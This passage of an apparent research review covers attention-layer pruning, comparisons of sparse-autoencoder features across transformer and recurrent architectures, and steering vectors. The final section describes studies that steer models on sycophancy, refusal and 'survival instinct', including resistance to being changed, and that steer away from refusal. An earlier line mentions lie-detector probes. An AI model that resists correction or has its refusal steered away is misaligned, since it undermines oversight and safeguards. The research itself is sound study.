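averaged over the tokens of some sample text. If $x$ is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), the score is 0.005. If the layer adds (0, 10), the score is 0.29. The method deletes the lowest-scoring layers all at once, without retraining, and the residual stream then passes straight to the next MLP. Deep layers scored lowest, apart from the last few.

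The same formula can rank MLPs, but deleting them does far more damage. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) quotes the best-known figures, which come from the journal version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, averaged 0.703 accuracy when intact, 0.697 without eight attention layers and 0.534 without eight MLP layers. The 2024 version used eight multiple-choice benchmarks on which guessing would score about 0.375. Against that baseline, deleting the MLPs removed about half of Mistral's lead over guessing, while deleting the attention layers removed less than 2 percent.

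How much accuracy a model loses when MLP layers are removed depends on which layers they are. He et al. measured 61.7 percent on MMLU for Mistral without four MLP layers, while another study that Tropeano et al. cite found less than 30 percent.

Removing more and more attention layers eventually hurts performance. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored 65.5 percent on MMLU when intact, 63.9 percent without 12 of its 32 attention layers and 38.2 percent without 16. Bick and colleagues found that a similar Llama model has read the answer options by layer 17, so going from 12 to 16 deletions may have removed heads that do this. Removing 32 of the 80 attention layers in Llama 3 70B did not lower its average score.

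Saikumar and Varghese (2025) point out in *GatePrune* that cosine similarity ignores changes in a vector's length. If a layer's input $x$ is (10, 0) and the layer adds another (10, 0), the residual stream doubles but the score based on cosine similarity is zero. Their method, which needs no sample text, multiplies each layer's query matrix by its key matrix and ranks layers by the size of the product, because a small product makes all attention scores nearly equal. Their results suggest that only certain layers are redundant. When they deleted ten attention layers from Vicuna 7B, perplexity was 10.0 with this ranking, 12.6 with the cosine ranking and 356 with layers chosen at random.

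### Tasks that need late attention

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, skipped attention in every layer from a chosen one to the top. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B on three datasets: naming capital cities, answering questions about a paragraph, and summarising news articles. Skipping late attention did little harm in some tests. On capitals, all three models did about as well as usual when skipping began after layer 20 to 25 of 32. On the paragraph questions, Llama 2 kept its score when skipping began at layer 27, but Mistral and Yi never fully matched their usual scores.

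The fourth dataset consisted of sums such as 1+2+3, with single-digit answers. The three general models did so poorly on these that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics. Skipping attention reduced its accuracy to chance, regardless of the layer at which the skipping began.

Another experiment let the later layers attend to earlier tokens but froze those tokens' vectors at an earlier layer. Llemma did about as well as usual when the vectors were frozen from layer 16 on. Its late layers therefore need to read earlier tokens, but the model has finished processing those tokens by layer 16. Both the model and the task differ from those in the capitals experiment, so Llemma may be unusually dependent on late attention. Testing Llemma on capitals would help separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

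Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, used a milder form of deletion on the top eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They removed the queries and keys, so no token could read another, but let each token write a scaled-down copy of its own value. The effect depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Intact | Top eight layers pruned |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 65.3 | 64.8 |
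| TriviaQA, short factual answers | 70.6 | 61.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 49.7 | 36.2 |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 62.9 | 34.5 |
| LCC, completing code | 68.7 | 14.5 |

Liu and Liu suggest that errors accumulate over a long answer, and that picking one of a few options is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. Both probably contribute, but accumulating errors can't explain Llemma's failure on one-digit answers. Many pruning studies rely on multiple-choice benchmarks, so they will underestimate how much models use late attention.

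Saikumar and Varghese removed four attention layers from Llama 3.1 8B and measured perplexity on whole books. Perplexity rose by 0.58 at 4,000 tokens and by 0.56 at 64,000, so the increase did not grow with length. But most words in a book are predictable from nearby text, so perplexity barely reflects how well the model predicts the rare words that depend on a distant passage. A needle test on the same pruned model would be more informative.

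### Why models can lose these layers

Liu and Liu argue that token vectors become too alike in the later layers for attention to distinguish them. They prove that as the average cosine similarity between tokens approaches 1, the tokens' keys become nearly the same. A head then spreads its attention evenly across the tokens.

The theorem doesn't show that real models reach this state. As evidence that they do, Liu and Liu cite other studies in which importance scores fall with depth. But those scores compare a token with itself before and after a layer, not with other tokens. Attention sinks are also evidence against evenly spread attention. Nearly every head in Llama 3 8B has one, so even the late heads distinguish at least one token from the rest.

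Saikumar and Varghese propose instead that late attention layers learn during pretraining to suppress their own output. They measured the length of what layer $\ell$ adds relative to the length of what it receives, summed over tokens:

$$r_\ell=\frac{\sum_t\|a_\ell(x_t)\|}{\sum_t\|x_t\|}.$$

In two Vicuna models and Llama 2 13B, this ratio was above 1 in the early layers, level in the middle, and close to zero near the end. The paper also checked whether the next MLP amplifies the effect of removing a small contribution. When attention was deleted from the first LLaMA 13B one layer at a time, the output of the whole block, including its MLP, kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.983 with the original in every layer that the paper's method would remove.

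These measurements show that late attention adds little, but they don't show that the layers learned to suppress it. The ratio would also fall if the residual stream grew longer with depth while attention output stayed the same. He and colleagues also found redundant attention layers in randomly initialised models. An untrained head averages almost evenly over the tokens it attends to, and the average of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is a tenth as long as each of them, so the head's output can be small without any learned suppression. In the 2024 version of their paper, they tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that the importance of its MLPs rose gradually, while that of its attention layers started low and changed much more slowly. Training may still determine which layers stay unimportant.

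He and colleagues attribute the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, very similar token vectors and small attention outputs. Attention sinks would produce both the sparse patterns and the small outputs. An accidental result from Liu and Liu fits this explanation, since heads that normally write almost nothing would do harm if forced to write at full strength. When each token in the pruned layers wrote its own value at full strength, accuracy on TriviaQA was 12.4 percent, versus 61.5 percent with the values scaled down. The best scale was between 0 and 0.2 in most of the eight layers. If sinks are the reason, late attention should be just as removable in models that use output gates instead of sinks.

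### Explanations and confidence after pruning

A model can keep its accuracy while its behaviour changes in other ways. Tropeano and colleagues looked for such changes in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. They removed attention layers one at a time in the order given by the cosine ranking, up to 16 of the 32 or 36 in each model. They tested the models on eight datasets covering question answering, the sentiment of short texts, and whether one sentence follows from another.

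The explanations in this study are scores for the words of the input. Two methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, hide different parts of the input, record how the model's confidence changes, and estimate how much each word contributed. Neither looks inside the network. Tropeano and colleagues measured faithfulness, meaning how well these scores reflect what the model relies on, in two ways. With $p(x)$ for the model's confidence in its answer and $r_k$ for the top $k$ percent of tokens, they averaged over several values of $k$ up to 50:

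$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r_k).$$

If deleting the top words lowers the model's confidence from 90 to 40 percent, comprehensiveness is 0.5. If keeping only the top words lowers it from 90 to 80 percent, sufficiency is 0.1. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.06. Comprehensiveness was less predictable, as these results with LIME show:

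| Attention layers removed | Llama 2, BoolQ: accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Llama 3, BoolQ: accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Mistral, ARC Easy: accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.809 | 0.266 |
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.267 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.808 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 0.779 | 0.294 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.804 | 0.278 |
| 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.798 | 0.280 |
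| 12 | 0.747 | 0.076 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.761 | 0.270 |
| 16 | 0.646 | −0.004 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.592 | 0.213 |

Removing attention from the later layers cut the comprehensiveness of Llama 2's explanations by 60 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but barely changed the model's accuracy. In Llama 3, removing attention from a single layer caused most of the drop, and removing it from three more reversed it. Mistral's explanations on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, stayed about as comprehensive until the model's accuracy collapsed.

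Tropeano and colleagues judged explanations less faithful after pruning in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. Swings in faithfulness without matching changes in accuracy occurred mostly in the sentiment datasets, where they appeared in 24 of 30 combinations, and never in the multiple-choice questions. The sentiment labels are a token or two long, so noise in a single token has more effect on the measured confidence.

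Part of the decline may come from the measure. Deleting words can't lower the model's confidence below zero, so a model that starts out less confident tends to score lower even if its explanations are equally good. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge this. Sufficiency also tended to fall, which by itself would mean better explanations. Dividing both measures by the initial confidence would show how much of the decline remains.

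They measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, by sorting predictions into ten bins by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big| .$$

If 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 40 have 0.6 for both, the calibration error is 0.06, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all 100. Pruning made calibration worse in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The main exception was Qwen3 on sentiment tasks, where calibration improved, possibly because confidence and accuracy fell together.

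Four people also marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of inputs. Pruning only slightly reduced the overlap between their choices and the models' top words. A pruned model's explanation can therefore look as sensible as before even though it reflects the model's behaviour less well.

The study used one prompt per dataset and 200 examples for each faithfulness result. It didn't compare attention pruning with other forms of compression, so the instability may be common to any change of similar size. But LIME and Kernel SHAP scores are computed only from a model's responses to altered inputs, so large changes in the scores mean that the pruned model responds differently to those inputs, even where it answers the original questions just as accurately.

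### Heads in layers that can go

A pruned model may still do a task after losing the parts that normally carry it out. GPT-2 small does so without its regular name movers, and Qwen3.5-9B does so without its Address block. Deleting a layer therefore shows whether the model can do the task without it, but not whether the intact model uses it.

The ranking can also overlook specialised heads, because it averages over ordinary text. Suppose a head matters at one token in a thousand, where it turns the residual stream enough to lower the cosine similarity to 0.5. If the layer changes nothing at the other 999 tokens, its importance score is 0.0005, and the method will delete it early. The loss will not show up on a benchmark that rarely uses the head. Name copying could disappear this way, since it happens at the end of particular sentences.

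Ben-Artzy and Schwartz offer a way to find out when a model has finished copying information to the last token. They asked a model for the capital of Italy and replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" at one layer. The model answered "Paris" when the swap was made in about the first two thirds of the network. It answered "Rome" when the swap was made later, because the last token already had the information about Italy. Late heads may have little left to copy on this task, but copying could finish later on other tasks. Repeating the swap with names in a sentence would show whether the heads that copy them fall before or after that point.

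How easy a head is to interpret also doesn't show whether it matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a translation model in which researchers ablated each of 48 heads. Removing 17 caused substantial damage, and removing 18 caused very little. Some of the dispensable heads had clear attention patterns, while some of the critical ones were hard to interpret.

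None of these studies traced a named circuit before and after deleting whole attention layers. For the name task, researchers could delete Mistral's eight lowest-ranked attention layers, check that the model still picks the right name, and use path patching to find which heads now supply it. Hybrids would need a separate test because they have fewer attention layers, so each may matter more, and a ranking from a transformer may not carry over.

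### Probes and features fitted before pruning

Deleting a layer doesn't affect the layers before it, so a probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reads from an earlier layer receives exactly the same activations for the same text. When Saikumar and Varghese removed 16 attention layers from Llama 2 13B, the lowest was layer 23 of 40, so a probe at layer 20 would give identical readings in the original and pruned models. But those readings might no longer predict what the model does, because the later layers that process the activations have changed.

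After the first deleted layer, the activations shift, and no study appears to have tested existing probes or SAEs there. The nearest evidence comes from weight pruning, which sets individual weights to zero throughout the network. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, prove a bound that applies to any shift $\delta$ in the activations. If $f(x)$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, then

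$$\|x'-f(x')\|\le\|x-f(x)\|+(1+L)\,\|\delta\|,\qquad x'=x+\delta,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the SAE's output can change with its input. Late attention layers add little, so deleting one should cause only a small shift, though the shifts from several deletions can add up. Gupte and colleagues found SAEs in the middle layers most vulnerable to weight pruning. Late attention pruning would leave many of those untouched.

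A small reconstruction error does not show that the model still works. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied an existing SAE to Gemma 3 1B after setting half of the model's weights to zero with Wanda, a pruning method that takes typical inputs into account. The share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1 to 2.4 percent, while the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020.

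For probes, the closest study is *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025), which examines the internal states that lie detectors use in Llama 3.1 8B after the same kind of weight pruning. Deleting attention layers differs from pruning because it can remove one source of a signal completely and leave the others intact. A probe that relied on information from a deleted layer could therefore fail even if the activations shifted little on average.

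## Whether different architectures learn the same features

An SAE fitted to one model does not work on a model with a different architecture, because the two residual streams have unrelated coordinates. To compare features, researchers train a separate SAE on each model, run both models on the same text, and look for pairs of features that respond to the same tokens. Studies using this method on small transformers and Mamba models have reported very different numbers of matching features, mostly because they measured different things.

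### Matching features by when they fire

For an activation $x$, an SAE computes the strength of each feature and then rebuilds $x$ from the features' directions $d_i$:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large total activation, so only a few features are active at any token. To match features, researchers list each feature's activations over the whole text. With $p_i$ for the list of feature $i$ in the first model and $m_j$ for the list of feature $j$ in the second, the score of feature $i$ is

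$$\rho_i=\max_j\;\text{corr}(p_i,m_j).$$

Suppose a text has six tokens and a feature in the first model has activations (2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0). The second model has three features:

| Feature in the second model | Activations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0) | 0.85 |
| B | (2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | −0.50 |

The best match is A, with a score of 0.85. The score is below 1 because A fires on the right tokens but with different strengths.

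Taking the best match inflates scores, even between unrelated features. If every feature fires on two random tokens out of six, always with the same strength, there are 15 possible patterns. Any one candidate then has a 1 in 15 chance of matching perfectly, and the chance that at least one of 50 candidates does is 97 percent. A longer text makes such chance matches rare, but a larger dictionary is still more likely to contain some feature with the same obvious trigger, such as a comma. A best-match score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline that uses dictionaries of similar size.

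### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues, who also traced induction in Mamba-130M, ran the comparison with the best baselines. They compared Mamba with Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer, training data and residual stream width. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models and recorded activations on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they found the best match in Mamba. As baselines, they also found the best match in a second Pythia trained from a different random seed and in a second set of SAEs trained on the first Pythia.

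| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with new SAEs | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average match score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. For over 60 percent of features, the scores across architectures and across seeds were nearly equal. The real effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so had twice as many candidate features to match. Individual neurons hardly matched between the two models, so the result depends on using SAEs.

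Simple features matched best. Over 30 percent of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba feature, and those with correlations near 1 typically fired on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Features with a broader theme mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two matched features fired in the same contexts but with different strengths, like A in the example. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. When GPT-4o rated the features' complexity, the simpler ones also tended to match better.

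These simple features raise the average without showing much about what the models learned. Any network that keeps the current token's identity in its residual stream could support a comma feature. Comparing each feature's score in Mamba with its score in the second Pythia removes much of this problem, because a comma feature scores highly in both. A baseline with untrained networks would also show how many matches depend on learning.

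Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Match scores fell in later layers, where features tend to be more complex. Matching Mamba's features to Pythia's gave somewhat higher scores because Mamba has more layers of simple features. Repeating the comparison with RWKV-169M gave slightly lower scores but the same overall pattern.

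### How reproducible the features are

Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model scored only 0.81, so some of the mismatch between architectures comes from the SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 percent of their features. If SAEs trained on two different architectures also shared 30 percent, the architecture might have had no effect.

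Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, the average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing these unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones.

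As a group, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every SAE, so the SAEs seem to have found the same information and divided it up differently. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares maps of how features influence one another, using SAEs trained from different seeds. Matching features one to one preserved 0.22 of a map's structure. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other SAE preserved 0.57, so a feature with no single counterpart can still be present as a mixture.

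Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning one dictionary for two models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) set aside part of the dictionary for features that only one model has. Their examples include a gpt-oss-20b feature for refusing requests for copyrighted material. All the models they name are transformers, so training a crosscoder on Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be a useful next step.

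### 99.98 percent or 5 percent

Two 2026 papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about how many features Mamba shares with transformers. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98 percent of Mamba-130M's features align with features in Pythia-70M. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small, but say that only 5 percent of features are transferable. The next table sets these results beside the earlier one:

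| | 0.74 on average | 99.98% aligned | 5% transferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
| Features per SAE | 24,576 in both models | 12,288 in Mamba, 32,768 in Pythia | 230 in Mamba |
| Measure | Correlation of activations | Overlap of the tokens on which features fire | Not defined |
| Baseline | Other seeds, other SAEs, neurons | None | None |

Nagaraj and colleagues ignored how strongly features fire and used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. In the six-token example, A would score a perfect 1 and B would score 1/3. The best matches for Mamba's 12,288 features scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and they counted any score above 0.35 as aligned. If two features each fire on 100 tokens, a score of 0.35 means they share 52 of those tokens, and even the best match,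 at 0.41, would share only 58.

Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold from the observed scores and acknowledge that they had no chance baseline, which could matter a great deal. Two unrelated features that each fire on 55 percent of tokens would have a Jaccard index of about 0.38, in the middle of the "aligned" range. SAE features should fire much less often than that, but nearly identical scores for 12,285 features are suspicious, especially since Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect matches. The few exceptions respond to specific things, such as the slashes in web addresses, as one would expect if most of the other features fired very often. Measuring how often each feature fires would settle whether they do.

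The paper also describes a Mamba feature that responds to web addresses, hyphens, timestamps and some capital letters, while its best match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after timestamps. The paper suggests that Mamba's fixed-size state forces unrelated patterns into one feature. But this is only one pair of features, and Mamba's SAE had fewer than half as many features as Pythia's, which could also explain why one feature covers several patterns.

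The 5 percent figure is no more reliable. It comes from one paragraph in an appendix that doesn't define "transferable" or explain how the similarity of 0.78 was calculated. The SAE has 230 features for 768 channels, so it compresses its input, whereas SAEs used to find features normally have many more features than channels. GPT-2 Small and Mamba-130M were also trained on different data, and the study has no second transformer for comparison.

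The smaller claim by Wang and colleagues holds up, although neither headline figure does. In models of this size, changing the architecture affects the best matches only slightly more than changing the seed does.

### Activation subspace bottlenecks in Mamba

The main subject of the paper by Sunku Mohan and colleagues is a possible bottleneck in Mamba's information flow. In each layer of Mamba-130M, they used the implied attention matrix to give every token a weight $\tilde w_t$ between 0 and 1, then added up the layer's hidden states $h_t$:

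$$z=\sum_t \tilde w_t\,h_t .$$

The paper calls the components of this sum activation subspaces, but there are 768 per layer, so each appears to be a single channel. A method that splits the model's parameters into sparsely used parts singled out layer 20 of 24. That layer's entropy, which measures how widely its computation spreads over those parts, was 1.19, compared with 1.02 in layer 19 and 0.92 in layer 21. Much of the effect came from a parameter that helps set how strongly a new token updates the state.

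In layer 20, 668 channels varied strongly across texts. The team zeroed each one separately and measured next-token accuracy. Accuracy fell by more than 2 percent for 435 channels and changed by at most 2 percent for another 155. Their steering method multiplies the first group by five and the second by two whenever the model runs. This raised Mamba-130M's score on a needle-in-a-haystack test from 84 to 92 percent. The team reports an average improvement of 8.27 percent across seven recurrent models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task.

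Several other results make this hard to accept as evidence of a bottleneck:

- Removing all of the strongly varying channels together raised accuracy from 63.5 to 78.0 percent. The paper argues that the layer concentrates too much information in them, but then amplifying them should make things worse.
- In the experiment that compared different layers, steering layer 20 gave 72.5 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, which was exactly the unsteered score. Elsewhere, the paper reports a gain of 17.5 percent on the same benchmark.
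- Unsteered Mamba-130M scored 100 percent on LongBench v2, a difficult test of questions about long documents, with the inputs cut to 256 tokens. The scoring must differ from the standard version.

The team also disrupted channels related to factual knowledge. Mamba's perplexity rose by an average of about 198 percent across nine kinds of fact, while GPT-2's changed much less. The 394 percent increase the team reports for Mamba is for only one of the nine.

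As a further test, they trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, which improved on several long-context benchmarks. But they made several changes at once, including adding a sparse form of attention, and did not test each change separately, so the gains could come from the attention alone. Layer 20 may well be unusual, but these experiments don't establish that it limits Mamba's performance.

### Number features in three architectures

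Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) ran a better-controlled comparison of one kind of feature, the representation of numbers. They trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network), each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. They then examined each model's starting vectors for the tokens 0 to 999.

In all three models, parts of these vectors repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The team also tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder after division by 2 or 10, which shows whether it is odd or even and what its last digit is. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

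| Model | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |

The LSTM's ten-number pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but numbers with the same last digit also differed from one another in ways that kept the probe from detecting it. Even a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text has the same periods. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one of the same overall frequency, a transformer trained on the altered text still had the repeating patterns, but the probes failed. Two models can therefore look alike on one measure because of the data, even when only one has a feature that a linear probe can use.

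Adding residual connections to the LSTM made its numbers readable. This suggests that the feature depends more on the residual stream, which Gated DeltaNet keeps, than on attention. The evidence covers only starting vectors, so it doesn't show whether features that combine several tokens survive equally well.

### Early and late layers

Instead of matching features, researchers can compare whole activation vectors. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this for 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per problem and the average of each column subtracted, then

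$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that interpretability findings about how models process input should carry over between architectures, while findings about later reasoning probably won't.

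Their data only weakly support this. All 16 models are transformers with softmax attention, so none of the differences come from replacing it. Randomly initialised versions had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so the early similarity may come more from the shared design than from anything the models learned. The late result is also uncertain, because Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate test. Even a reliable low score would not rule out shared features, since CKA gives most weight to the directions with the greatest variation.

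*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 transformers, recurrent models and hybrids by effective rank, which measures how many directions the token vectors in a text use. The effective rank is 2 if the vectors use two directions equally, and 1.4 if one of the two has 90 percent of the weight.

In the average transformer, the last layer had 87 percent of the highest effective rank reached in any layer. The average for recurrent models was 55 percent, but they varied widely:

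| Model | Share of peak effective rank left at the output |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 30% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 36% |
| Gated DeltaNet 1.3B | 92% |
| Qwen3.5 2B (hybrid) | 83% |

The late drop is therefore more a property of Mamba than of recurrence in general, and results from Mamba may not generalize well to hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet. The drop also depends on training. When Hoang and colleagues replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, the recurrent models had a higher effective rank at the output than the transformers. Two models with the same effective rank could still represent different features.

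### Features in the recurrent state

All the comparisons so far use the residual stream, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, but a recurrent layer also has a state that carries information from token to token. After a story mentions "Avada Kedavra", for example, Mamba's state can store that pair of words until "Avada" appears again. An SAE trained on the residual stream can detect the pair when it enters or leaves the state, but not while it is stored there.

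In a Gated DeltaNet layer, each token writes a matrix to the state, formed from a value vector and a key vector. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, describes an SAE whose features have this same form. It approximates the state $S_t$, after subtracting its average $M$, as

$$S_t-M\approx\sum_i a_i\,v_i w_i^{\top},$$

where only a few of the strengths $a_i$ are above zero. The vector $w_i$ acts as a key and $v_i$ as the value stored under it. With $w=(3,0)$ and $v=(1,2)$, for example, the query (1, 0) returns (3, 6) and the query (0, 1) returns nothing. Because each feature looks like a single write, a researcher can remove the model's own write and put the feature in its place.

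Young trained these SAEs on Qwen3.5-0.8B and tested them in this way. At each position where a feature was active, one run used the feature in place of the model's write, another deleted the write, and a third used a random feature of the same strength. The table gives the median change in the model's next-token predictions, measured by KL divergence, where 0 means no change:

| Layer | SAE feature | Write deleted | Random feature | SAE feature better than deletion |
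|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The SAE feature did better than deletion at 92.4 percent of the 4,851 positions. But deletion is a weak baseline, and most of the disturbance remained in layers 1 and 17. In the main head that Young studied, 316 of the 2,048 features activated at least once on held-out text. One fired on punctuation next to list numbers, and another on pieces of newly introduced names.

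A formula predicts how adding a feature to the state changes the score of a later token:

$$\Delta\ell\approx G\,(w_i\cdot q_t)\,(v_i\cdot u).$$

Here $G$ is how much of the state survives until token $t$, $q_t$ is the query that reads it, and $u$ is the output vector of the token being scored. If half the state survives and the two products are 2 and 3, the score rises by 3. For eight features in the main head, the formula explained a median of 98 percent of the variation in the measured effects. It was much less accurate for directions chosen to promote a particular token, where it usually predicted the sign of the effect but not its size.

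Those directions could still change the model's output. Young took tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote their directions into the state at three positions, at three times the normal strength. The share of these tokens that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33 to 100 percent. Across all the token types tested, the share rose only from 8 to 25 percent.

The method carries over to some recurrent models but not others. In Mamba-2, with features adapted to its different writes, the replacement did better than deletion at 88 percent of positions, but the formula and the method for promoting tokens both failed. The replacement did no better than chance in RWKV-7 or in the head Young tested in Qwen3.5-4B. The SAE for that head reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so accurate reconstruction is evidently not enough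 to find features that can replace a write.

It is also unclear how much the special form of WriteSAE's features helps. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and reduced each of its features to the nearest single write. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, this version beat deletion at 91.4 percent of positions, compared with 91.3 percent for WriteSAE. On Mamba-2, the figures were 76 percent for this version and 83 percent for WriteSAE.

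Fewer than 1 percent of WriteSAE's features reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9 when Young changed the seed. That threshold is stricter than the 0.7 Gerasimov and colleagues used, but the low rate still makes individual state features a poor basis for counting what two models share. A transformer also has no state matrix to compare these features with. Researchers could still match features by when they fire, using WriteSAE on Olmo Hybrid and an ordinary SAE on Olmo 3. Training each SAE with several seeds would show how much of any mismatch comes from the method.

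## Steering vectors, probes and the direction for refusal

An SAE produces thousands of features that researchers then have to interpret. To study a single property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, they can instead compute one direction in the residual stream from labelled examples. The direction is called a steering vector if they add it to the activations, and a linear probe if they use it to score them. Neither method needs attention weights, so both should work on any model with a residual stream. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested this on Mamba and RWKV.

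### Steering with a difference of averages

To make a steering vector for a behaviour $z$, researchers record activations on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that don't, and subtract the averages:

$$v_\ell=\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid\neg z].$$

If the activations at layer $\ell$ average (4, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 2) without it, the steering vector is their difference, (3, −1). Adding a multiple of it while the model writes should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely.

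Paulo and colleagues used two-option questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. One question was whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. They compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer pretrained on the same data. They also compared RWKV-5 7B with Llama 2 7B.

Steering worked best in the middle layers of all four models, but the effects were moderate. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM, and had almost no effect on sycophancy in either. RWKV-5 responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more predictably, since stronger steering didn't always have a stronger effect in Llama 2. These figures come from the best layer for each setting, so choosing a layer in advance would give smaller effects. Recurrence is probably not the main reason for Mamba's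 weak response, because BTLM, the matched transformer, was also hard to steer.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) suggests why steering might still work without softmax attention. The study steered a transformer toward or away from refusal while holding every attention weight at its value from an unsteered run. The steering vector could then change the information that heads took from each token, but not how much weight each token received. Steering worked nearly as well as it did when the attention weights could change. Recurrent layers also compute what they store from the residual stream, so a steering vector can affect them in a similar way.

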